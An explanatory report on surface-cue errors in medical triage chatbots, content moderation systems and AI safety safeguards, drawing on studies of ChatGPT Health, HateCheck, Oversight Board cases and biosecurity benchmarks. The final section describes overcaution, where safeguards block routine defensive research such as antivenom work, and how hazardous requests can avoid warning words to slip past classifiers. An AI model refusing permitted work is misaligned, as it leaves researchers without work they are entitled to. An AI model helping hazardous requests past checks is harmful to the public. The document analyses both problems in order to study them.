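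Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the system recognizes emergencies with a classic presentation but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, told OPB that the difficult cases had an "element of time" (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The results fit that explanation, but it rests on comparing two difficult scenarios with four classic ones. The researchers also ran the four classic scenarios on January 27, by which time OpenAI may have updated the model.

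ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest that it gave too much weight to reassuring signs. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, could exhale at only about 60% of the usual best rate and had slightly too much carbon dioxide in the blood. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring. In one answer, ChatGPT Health called it an early sign of poor ventilation. But its answers repeatedly cited how the patient looked, for instance "still talking in full sentences and not using accessory muscles", the extra muscles people use when they struggle to breathe. It also correctly identified the other patient's illness as DKA, but then pointed out that the patient was alert and could keep down sips of fluid.

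This is close to a textbook surface-similarity mistake, since the system mentioned the decisive fact but gave it less weight than the patient's mild appearance. However, a model's written explanation may not reflect what determined its answer, and this interpretation fits only the version with test results. The symptoms-only asthma vignette leaves out the carbon dioxide reading but keeps D as the correct answer. ChatGPT Health got that version wrong 15 times out of 16, compared with 13 out of 16 when it had the results, and missing information may explain some of those 15 errors.

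Adding test results seems to have made ChatGPT Health worse at triaging diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms but missed the emergency in 5 of the 16 that included laboratory results, and its explanations mentioned that potassium and creatinine were normal. This is only one scenario, and across both emergencies the effect of adding data was not statistically significant.

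The study also found many false alarms. When the physicians had judged that a patient could stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care in 65% of answers. It did so in 31 of 32 answers about a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, which the physicians considered safe to monitor. The mention of blood may explain these answers, but a developer might also deliberately make a chatbot cautious enough to send such a patient to a doctor. Missing information mattered here too. The false alarm rate was 95% without test results and 34% with them.

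### An erratic crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often the banner appeared for seven patients with suicidal thoughts, using 16 variants of each patient's message with test results and 16 without. For one patient who had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal test results.

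Normal blood results don't make suicide less likely, so the risk was the same in both versions. The table of results may have made the message resemble a routine question about laboratory tests. But in another scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message included test results and in only 7 of 16 when it didn't, so no simple rule about laboratory values explains both scenarios.

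In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni described the crisis alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more reliably for patients who had not named a method. An alert appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, and in 23 of 96 (24%) to those with active thoughts but no method. In each group, all the alerts came from a single scenario, so changing one scenario could reverse the order. "Erratic" describes the pattern better than "inverted", but erratic crisis alerts are still a serious problem.

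The letters were much more reliable. Among the clear psychiatric cases, ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency in only 1 of 64 answers. The banner's trigger therefore seems to work separately from the judgment that produces the letter.

### When a relative plays the symptoms down

In half of the variants, the patient's message included a remark from family or friends that minimized the symptoms, while the patient's condition stayed the same.

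In edge cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from its baseline answer in 32 of 240 variants with the remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without it (3.3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, meaning that the odds of a different recommendation (the chance that it differs divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 11.7 times as high with the remark. The totals alone give a ratio of only about 4.5. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same case. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain.

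Its practical importance is also limited. Of the 40 changed recommendations, 21 were towards less urgent care, just over half. Only 3 of the 480 edge-case answers fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. In clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, the remark had no significant effect, and under-triage was slightly lower with it (13.4%) than without it (17.9%). Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such framing has less influence when the clinical evidence is strong than in borderline cases.

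### How much depends on the answer format?

OpenAI objected to the study's design. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context, and that the study did not reflect this. According to Gizmodo, the company also argued that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk. The study's prompt did tell the chatbot to pick a letter even if it would normally ask for more information. When reviewers raised a similar criticism, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that real messages are less complete and less clear than their vignettes, so the chatbot was unlikely to perform better in real use.

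Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they gave the 60 released vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one condition, they used the original prompt word for word. In another, they had each vignette rewritten in a patient's natural language, with the same facts, and let the models answer freely. Two language models then converted the answers into letters. In a further condition, the models read the natural wording but had to answer with a single letter.

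The table shows how often the answers fell short of D on the two emergencies. A range means the two judging models disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, natural wording, free text | Six models, natural wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
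| DKA, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| **All four** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

The under-triage rate for the same models and cases therefore ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the format. Every free-text miss was a C, but many of these answers were better than that letter suggests. For DKA without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judging models were told to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to find out or report.

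This is a strong argument against treating 52% as the rate at which AI chatbots miss emergencies, but the prompt format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt, the six other models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 variants. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic variant of each vignette. On those four basic variants, ChatGPT Health made one error, on the same asthma case.

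All the systems tended to miss the symptoms-only asthma vignette in every format, which could mean that they share a blind spot or that D, the emergency department, is the wrong answer. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team, who reviewed a sample of answers without knowing how the judging models had scored them, didn't think this patient clearly needed the emergency department, but the three physicians in the original study did. Since 28 of the 33 misses came from the two asthma vignettes, much of the 52% miss rate depends on which physicians are right about asthma.

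The answer format does not affect results consistently either. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma scenario, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to give a letter, but in all 25 runs when they answered freely. Two Claude models gave the correct answer every time in both formats. With the released vignettes, however, free text produced more misses. In the first version of the paper, the researchers blamed the evaluation format rather than the models' ability. They have since withdrawn that claim because their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the advice is scored.

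A related paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), looked for the effect inside small open models. In one of them, Gemma 3 4B, three internal features that respond to medical content were almost equally active whether the model had to answer with a letter or could answer freely. When a feature was active under both formats, its peak strength differed by at most 8.2%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues add that these features were inactive when the model chose its letter. The format therefore seems to affect how a model turns its reading of a case into an answer, with little effect on the reading itself, at least in models of this size.

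### Does more conversation help?

None of these tests let a patient reply, so they don't settle OpenAI's main argument. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call a test with scripted patient answers the most important missing experiment in the field. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. In it, six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read conversations between a triage nurse and a patient and assigned one of five urgency levels at several points in each conversation.

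The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels using weighted kappa, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large errors count more than small ones. Given the complete hospital record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They did worse with the conversations, and reading past the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, brought no significant improvement. The scores barely changed when the researchers deleted later parts of the conversation, but they did change when the opening exchange was deleted. When the researchers moved that exchange to the end, the scores recovered once the models had read it.

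In another experiment, the models and three clinicians could decide for themselves when they had read enough to assign a level. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians' high scores show that the conversations contained the necessary facts, so missing information can't explain the models' errors. The clinicians also tended to wait longer before deciding.

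Claude and GPT-5.5 could also list many of the warning signs from the later turns, and they found more of them in the most urgent cases. Yet in the four open models, the probability of the correct level fell as they read further, typically to between a half and a sixth of what it had been after the opening. The main complaint seems to act as a surface cue, much as "inclined plane" did for the physics novices.

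These results weaken the claim that a longer conversation would fix the problem, but they don't refute it. Language models wrote most of the conversations, and the tested models only read them. A chatbot that chooses its own questions might ask about the fact it needs and give the answer more weight.

### Psychiatric emergencies without the usual signs

In psychiatry, urgency depends more on what people say and do than on measurements. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 vignettes with the help of GPT-5.4, covering four levels of urgency similar to those used for ChatGPT Health. Each chatbot received one long message containing all the relevant facts, written as if by the patient or someone close to them.

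The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, each time recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed none. Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick accounted for 14 of the 23 misses.

The misses came from nine vignettes, and most followed the same pattern. The chatbot described a severe decline, then justified waiting because a standard sign of a psychiatric emergency, such as a suicide plan or violence, was absent. Seven chatbots made this mistake with a person whose panic disorder had become so severe that they had barely eaten for five days and were not safe alone. Qwen3 made it with a severely depressed single parent whose three young children were going without enough food or safe supervision. It gave more weight to the parent's lack of intent to self-harm than to the danger to the children.

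The absence of a cue can therefore mislead a classifier as much as its presence. Suicidal intent and violence accompany many psychiatric emergencies, and a system that has learned to look for them may treat a case without them as less serious. Three of the 23 misses don't fit this explanation. In one, a man with a hunting knife had tried to force his way into a neighbour's home. Llama 4 Maverick described the risk as immediate but chose the 24–48 hour level. In the other two, chatbots recommended immediate hospital admission but chose the same lower level. A pipeline that used only the label would have lost the correct advice.

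Far more errors went in the other direction, with 763 of 786 wrong answers recommending more urgent care than the vignette called for. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 20% of the time. But they usually ranked the cases in roughly the right order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a correction for each chatbot, such as treating some of its Cs as Bs, and applied it to newly written messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies. Much of the over-triage therefore seems to come from a cautious threshold rather than a reaction to alarming words, though the study did not test wording separately.

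Some of the answers treated as correct are also uncertain. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, and two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed 63% of the time. When the researchers limited emergencies to cases that at least three quarters of raters had placed at the highest level, the chatbots missed 35 of 430, or 8.1%. Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot, paid for the ratings, and three of the authors work for it as employees or contractors.

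The gap between 5.5% here and 52% for ChatGPT Health is hard to interpret because the cases, products and prompts all differ. Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite results for OpenEvidence, another medical AI product, on the same vignettes as ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, including 25% of those without test results and none of those with them. This makes it more likely that ChatGPT Health's errors on the cases with test results come from the product as well as the evaluation.

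### Confidence does not reveal the misses

The available studies give little reason to expect that a clinic could catch missed emergencies by having a person check the answers a chatbot is less confident about. In the psychiatric study, 96% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

ChatGPT Health reported its confidence as a percentage, averaging 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. This small gap seems to arise because some vignettes are easier than others. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette, confidence no longer predicted which were correct. The estimate was imprecise, so a modest relationship remains possible, but a reviewer who checked only low-confidence answers would be unlikely to find the misses.

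### Typos, tone and spacing

Real patient messages are often less cleanly written than the vignettes above. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing the style of patient messages while trying to keep the medical content the same. The changes included adding typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changing the patient's gender, and making the language anxious or dramatic. Four models, including GPT-4, then had to classify whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral.

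All nine kinds of change altered the models' advice on managing at home. Typos changed about 7% of those recommendations, extra spaces about 6% and dramatic language about 13%. The changes tended to reduce the care that models recommended, and dramatic language reduced it most. Typos made the advice on managing at home less consistent, but they did not reduce the recommended care by a statistically significant amount.

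Extra spaces are the clearest evidence in this study because they carry no medical information. Tone is more ambiguous, since anxious or dramatic wording can be evidence of how the patient is doing.

A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on changes in gender and tone and collected 7,356 judgments from ten physicians for comparison. On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the tone became more colourful.

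The researchers then kept only the cases in which most physicians gave the same answer before and after the change. On these, the physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The models' accuracy fell, by 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' stable answers make it less likely that the rewriting changed the medical facts. However, GPT-4o did the rewriting, and two messages can get the same yes-or-no answer without being medically equivalent.

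The two studies differ in the direction of the effect. In the 2025 study, changes in style tended to make models recommend less care. In the 2026 study, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and changes in style often made this worse. The studies used different models and cases, and either difference could explain the contrast. In both studies, advice changed with the style of a message, but the results don't support a general rule that dramatic patients get too little or too much care.

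Clinicians also respond to how a case is presented, though not always to the same features as models. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models were more sensitive than clinicians to gender and style, but that replacing a case description with an AI-written summary changed only the clinicians' decisions.

### Evidence from real patients

Nearly all of these results come from invented patients. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test is triage of real patients, where he believes human clinicians still do better. But *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff assigned the wrong triage level to about a third of the most urgent cases.

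*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared urgency ratings from two triage tools for patients with those that nurses had recorded in an emergency department. Unlike the tools, the nurses could see the patients and had their vital signs. If a tool rated a patient as less urgent than the nurse did, it might have misjudged the patient's description, or the description might have lacked the decisive fact. The comparison also covered mainly more urgent cases, so it can't show whether the tools would recognize patients who could safely stay at home.

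*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system already in use in India that triages messages about pregnancy and newborns, and separates reading a message from judging its urgency. At first, the developers gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it to decide whether each message was an emergency. To understand its mistakes, they had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time, which wasn't practical at their scale.

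In the current version, called TRACE, the language model only picks out symptoms from a fixed list and facts such as the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. Rules written by clinicians then decide whether the case is an emergency. A rule could, for example, treat a fever as more urgent in a newborn than in an older baby, however calmly the parent describes it. Clinicians have added 48 rules so far without changing the model's instructions, and they can trace each decision to the rule that produced it. The model still has to recognize symptoms in the parent's own words, so it can still miss one that is described mildly.

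## Why do moderation systems remove warnings and evidence of harm?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and videos a platform leaves up, restricts or removes. A system that relies on surface cues can remove health advice or footage of a war crime and leave up a harmful post written in mild language.

### How platforms find and remove posts

To find copies of known images and videos, large platforms use software that turns each one into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and looks for the same code in new uploads. The best-known tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, finds known images of child sexual abuse even after small alterations. For terrorist material, a group of technology companies shares a database that held over 300,000 hashes in July 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020), a report on the loss of evidence of war crimes.

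A hash identifies a file but doesn't show why someone posted it. This matters little for images of child sexual abuse, because most countries ban possessing them whatever the purpose. But if an armed group posts an execution video and a researcher reposts the same file to identify the killers, both copies have the same hash.

Hashes can't detect new material, so platforms also use classifiers, which score each post for categories such as nudity or hate. A classifier can give a harmless post a high score because it resembles the harmful examples from training. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) explains that commercial moderation services return such scores and leave each customer to set a threshold and decide what happens to posts that score above it. Some customers send borderline posts to a human reviewer, while others automatically delete everything above the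 threshold.

Reviewers can correct the classifier's mistakes if they see the context it missed. A reviewer who sees only one photo may have little more information than the software did. An appeal is often the first chance the person who posted it has to explain.

### Breast cancer symptoms removed as nudity

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms for the "Pink October" awareness campaign. Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post without human review, although Facebook, Instagram's owner, specifically allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer.

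The image had a Portuguese title that included the words "breast cancer", and captions named the symptoms. The automated system failed to recognize the title, according to *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a 2021 decision by the Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on Facebook's removals. If the classifier couldn't read text at all, it couldn't use the words that showed the image was about breast cancer, and retraining it on more images of nudity would not have helped. The Board recommended better detection of text in images.

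The user appealed to Facebook and then to the Oversight Board. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had taken the case, and told the Board that the removal had been a mistake. According to the Board, Facebook learned of the error only through the case. Facebook argued that the Board should drop the case because the post was back. The Board refused, partly because the post had been missing for the whole campaign, which it considered an irreversible harm.

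### War crimes footage removed as extremism

In July 2019, Nick Waters, an investigator at the journalism group Bellingcat, found a YouTube video of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen that killed at least 55 civilians. It was the clearest footage he had seen, showing the falling munition, the children it killed and enough of the landscape to confirm the location. The video had been online for years, but it was gone the next day. YouTube never explained the removal, so nobody outside the company can say which rule or cue led to it. Waters later learned that Mnemonic, a nonprofit that archives such footage, had saved a copy.

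Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 social media posts cited as evidence in its reports and found that 619 (11%) were no longer available. Mnemonic's Syrian Archive had saved more than 1.7 million YouTube videos, and 21% of them had disappeared from the site. Some users will have deleted or hidden their own posts, so neither figure is a rate of wrongful removal. Mnemonic also helped get 650,357 removed items reinstated, including records of chemical attacks and strikes on hospitals. These reinstatements are better evidence of mistakes, but they don't show how many of the original removals were automatic.

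The likely surface cues are graphic violence and links to armed groups, which appear in both propaganda and evidence. Sometimes the same video is both. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on seven videos of killings, some of which his own unit had posted. A classifier could have correctly labelled those videos as extremist, but deleting them could still have left prosecutors without a case.

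A more accurate label would not solve the problem for such videos. Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should quickly remove posts that could incite violence, and proposes that an independent body keep copies for investigators. US law already requires companies to preserve the child abuse material they remove. Preservation matters most for posts that a filter blocks before anyone sees them, because they leave no traces for investigators to follow. A European police officer who investigates war crimes said that posts removed later usually do leave traces, such as other people's comments, which he uses to work out what to request from the company.

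### A photo for the doctor

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father it calls only Mark. In February 2021, he took close-up photos of a swelling in his toddler's groin, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. The doctor diagnosed the problem and prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google, whose classifier flagged them as possible child abuse. The classifier was designed to find new abuse images, so it could flag photos based on their content, without matching them to known files.

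Two days later, Google disabled Mark's account, and he lost his email, phone number and photos of his son's first years. San Francisco police searched the account and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark appealed twice, first explaining the infection and later enclosing the police report, but Google refused to restore the account. A father in Houston, Cassio, had almost the same experience. A detective cleared him after seeing his messages to the pediatrician, but Google kept his account closed too.

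The first error was largely due to missing information, because the photos alone could not show why Mark had taken them. Google has people check flagged photos, but the company said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in these. During the appeals, Google had Mark's explanation and later the police report, but it stood by its decision. It also cited a video from the account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it was probably a family moment one morning.

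Mistakes like these are a small part of a system that also finds abused children. In 2021, the US clearinghouse for such reports alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims, a total that includes both boys.

### HateCheck and quoted hate

These cases show that the mistake happens but not how often. For hate speech, researchers have measured it with paired examples. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. One complained that systems flag people who quote a hateful statement to criticize it. The researchers then wrote 3,901 short posts for 18 tests of different kinds of hate and 11 tests of harmless posts that resemble hate. They built each harmless post by making a small change to a hateful one, so that "I hate immigrants" became "I love immigrants". Five trained annotators labelled every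 post, and the researchers dropped the 22 on which agreement was poor, along with others built from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

The study tested two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, each trained on a different collection of tweets. It also tested two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the share of posts that each system labelled correctly.

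| Type of post | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly hateful: "I hate [group]" | 89% | 91% | 99% | 8% |
| Quotes hate to condemn it | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Condemns hate without quoting it in full | 29% | 30% | 18% | 79% |
| Negates hate: "No [group] deserves to die" | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they insult | 40% | 33% | 28% | 19% |
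| Harmless swearing | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Perspective was the most accurate overall, yet it flagged 84% of the posts that quoted hate to condemn it. It almost never flagged harmless swearing, so it wasn't flagging every rude word. It seems to have learned that swearing is common in ordinary posts, but not that a sentence can contain a hateful phrase and reject it. Röttger and colleagues suggest training such systems on more examples of hateful phrases being quoted and rejected.

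SiftNinja's high scores on harmless posts are misleading because it rarely flagged anything. It flagged only 9% of the hateful posts but about 20% of the posts that condemned hate.

### Do newer models do better?

Some language models have done no better on the same test. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 misclassified an average of 94% of posts that quote hate to condemn it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. A 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues found that five commercial moderation services also removed posts arguing against hate.

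More recent models perform much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 posts (16%) that quoted hate to challenge it. The posts apparently come from HateCheck. If so, Perspective classified only 27 of them correctly in 2020. In its explanations, MiniMax identified the posts as quoting someone but still labeled the quoted words objectionable. This is a surface-similarity mistake in the strict sense, much like ChatGPT Health's asthma errors.

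OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol does better still on HateCheck as a whole. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports that it scored 0.976 out of 1 on macro-F1, which combines missed posts and false alarms and gives hateful and harmless posts equal weight. The paper does not report results for posts condemning hate separately, but a model with that score can have wrongly flagged at most about 77 harmless posts. Even if all 77 were among the 314 posts condemning hate, GPT-6 Sol would have labelled three quarters of the 314 correctly, compared with less than a fifth for Perspective.

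HateCheck has been public for years, so newer models may have seen it in training, and its posts are short and unambiguous. On two collections of real social media posts, GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.682 and 0.776. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since the collections define hate differently and annotators often disagree.

A written definition may not help a model do better, even if it states that condemnations are not hate. When Paschalides and colleagues gave smaller models and a specialized moderation model each collection's own definition, the results improved significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons and worsened significantly in another 8. In the individual results they examined, the definition changed up to 28% of a model's labels.

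The largest test on ordinary posts is less encouraging than HateCheck. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Only 0.29% were hateful. No system tested could catch most of the hateful tweets without flagging many harmless ones. GPT-5.1 caught a large share, but most of the tweets it flagged were not hateful. Of the tweets that the best conventional classifiers scored highest for hate, 38% were offensive but not aimed at a protected group. Quotations and mentions of hate caused many of the other false alarms.

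Much of the contrast with HateCheck arises because 69% of its posts are hateful, compared with about 0.3% of the tweets in the study. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Among 100,000 tweets like those in the study, it would flag 284 of the 290 hateful ones and 1,994 others, so seven of every eight flagged tweets would not be hateful.

### Harmful posts that look mild

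Some hateful posts contain no slurs or threats. For example, ToxiGen, a test collection, includes a statement written like a research finding that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. In the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective missed 21% of the hateful comments in a collection where most were explicit, but 75% of the hateful comments in ToxiGen. Language models generated much of ToxiGen, so the rate on real posts may differ.

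These misses were partly due to the threshold. Perspective ranked the ToxiGen statements fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate. Google's separate moderation service made the opposite error, labelling 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic, though half were harmless. This suggests that the mention of the group triggered the label.

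Some of the most serious misses have had a simpler cause than misjudged tone. In 2017, Myanmar's military used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority during a campaign of killing and expulsion. A Myanmar expert told Human Rights Watch that Facebook was slow to find these posts because it had too few Burmese-speaking moderators and its software couldn't read a common Burmese font. Facebook has since converted the font so that its software can read it.

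A platform may also leave up posts that it could have found. When Tonneau and colleagues checked the tweets they had collected after five months, 80% of the hateful ones were still online, and Twitter had been no more likely to remove violent hate than other hate. Scams and adult content were much more likely to disappear. The researchers attribute this to a lack of reviewers, because the classifiers ranked tweets well even though they made poor final decisions. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, which human reviewers could have checked first.

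### The case for automation

Platforms argue that there are too many posts for people alone to check quickly enough. Users posted 375 million public tweets on the one day that Tonneau and colleagues studied. YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first three months of 2020. Automated systems flagged 93% of them, and YouTube took down half of those before anyone watched them. Speed matters when a post can do harm within minutes. In 2019, a gunman who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast the attack live.

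Human review also harms the reviewers, who spend their days looking at violence and abuse, often for low pay. The Oversight Board accepts that platforms need automation to detect harmful posts and may sometimes need to remove them automatically, for example to stop the spread of intimate images shared without consent. It objects to automatic removal without safeguards such as audits and appeals reviewed by a person.

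In 2020, Twitter told Human Rights Watch that the technology was not accurate enough to fully automate decisions based on content, and that it used classifiers to choose which posts people should review first. Reviewing posts this way requires a large staff. In a simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, moderation teams of the size platforms reported would have prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of engagement with those in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The simulation assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears and recognize hate correctly, though even trained annotators often disagreed about what counted as hateful.

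### What a reported error rate leaves out

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, a platform that uses automated tools must include indicators of their accuracy and their possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. The Act itself sets no formula for either figure.

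A moderation system can have a low average error rate while removing nearly every post of one important kind. Suppose a nudity filter removes a million posts in a year and 20,000 of those removals are mistakes, an error rate of 2%. The mistakes include all 1,000 posts on the platform about breast cancer symptoms. If engineers fixed all 1,000, the error rate would fall only to 1.9%. Because this rate is based on removed posts, it also leaves out harmful posts that the filter missed.

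Platforms can estimate their errors by counting the removals they later reverse, but the result depends on the method. Facebook published these figures for January to March 2020, before the Act existed:

| Category | Removed | Appealed | Restored after appeal | Restored without appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist propaganda | 6.3 million | 180,100 | 22,900 | 199,200 |
| Graphic violence | 25.5 million | 479,700 | 119,500 | 1,500 |
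| Hate speech | 9.6 million | 1.3 million | 63,600 | 1,100 |
| Organized hate | 4.7 million | 232,900 | 57,300 | 11,300 |

For graphic violence, Facebook restored 25% of the posts whose owners appealed, but the restored posts were 0.5% of all those removed. The first figure probably overstates the error rate, since people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong. The second probably understates it, because fewer than 2% of removals led to an appeal, and some of the other posts may have been removed wrongly. For terrorist propaganda, nine out of ten restored posts came back without any appeal, so counting successful appeals would have missed nearly all of the mistakes that Facebook corrected. Both methods also treat a rejected appeal as a correct removal, so they would miss Google's mistake about Mark's photos.

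The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook regularly audit a representative sample of its automatic removals, which would avoid relying on appeals. Rare kinds of posts would still be hard to assess this way. In the nudity filter example, a random sample of 5,000 removals would contain only about five breast cancer posts.

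## Why do AI safeguards block defensive research and pass hazardous requests?

Deciding which requests an AI model may answer is much like content moderation. The hardest cases come from biology and cybersecurity, where the knowledge that protects people can also be used to harm them. A safeguard that relies on surface cues may block a scientist working on an antivenom and allow a dangerous request that reads like ordinary laboratory work.

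### How a safeguard decides

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and many also run separate classifiers alongside them. Anthropic did both for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. The classifiers look for possible misuse and can stop the main model from responding. A classifier can screen the request before the model answers it or the answer before the user sees it.

Some developers publish guard models, which label requests or answers as allowed or disallowed. Meta's Llama Guard 4 uses a fixed list of categories, one of which covers biological and other weapons. Shieldstral, which Mistral released in the summer of 2026, instead takes a policy written in ordinary language and returns a score for how likely a text is to violate it. The operator chooses the score at which a text counts as a violation.

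Outsiders know less about commercial providers' filters. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* points out that Google has discussed using probes and that Anthropic has mentioned classifiers that score answers. But a customer learns only that the provider blocked the request, not which part of the system did.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds its biology classifier. Staff write rules, called a constitution, about what to block and allow. They then develop training data based on those rules and train the classifier on it. If the classifier blocks a harmless request, the rules may prohibit that request, or the classifier may have misclassified it.

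Good rules are hard to write because much of this work is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In cybersecurity, a defender and an intruder may look for the same flaw in the same program. Their requests share a vocabulary and sometimes the entire technical content. When two people make identical requests for different reasons, it is impossible to tell them apart from the request alone.

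Sophisticated actors use the overlap between defensive and hazardous research to give their own research "plausible deniability", according to an Anthropic report quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

### Alarming routine work and mild-sounding threats

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents, which are models that can open files and run software, respond to requests whose wording is misleading about their danger. Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 research tasks. The 61 routine tasks come from published studies and often contain words such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion". One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which a team developing an antivenom might need. The other 46 are invented requests that involve a serious hazard but avoid obvious warning words,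 so an agent can recognize the danger only by analysing the material supplied with them.

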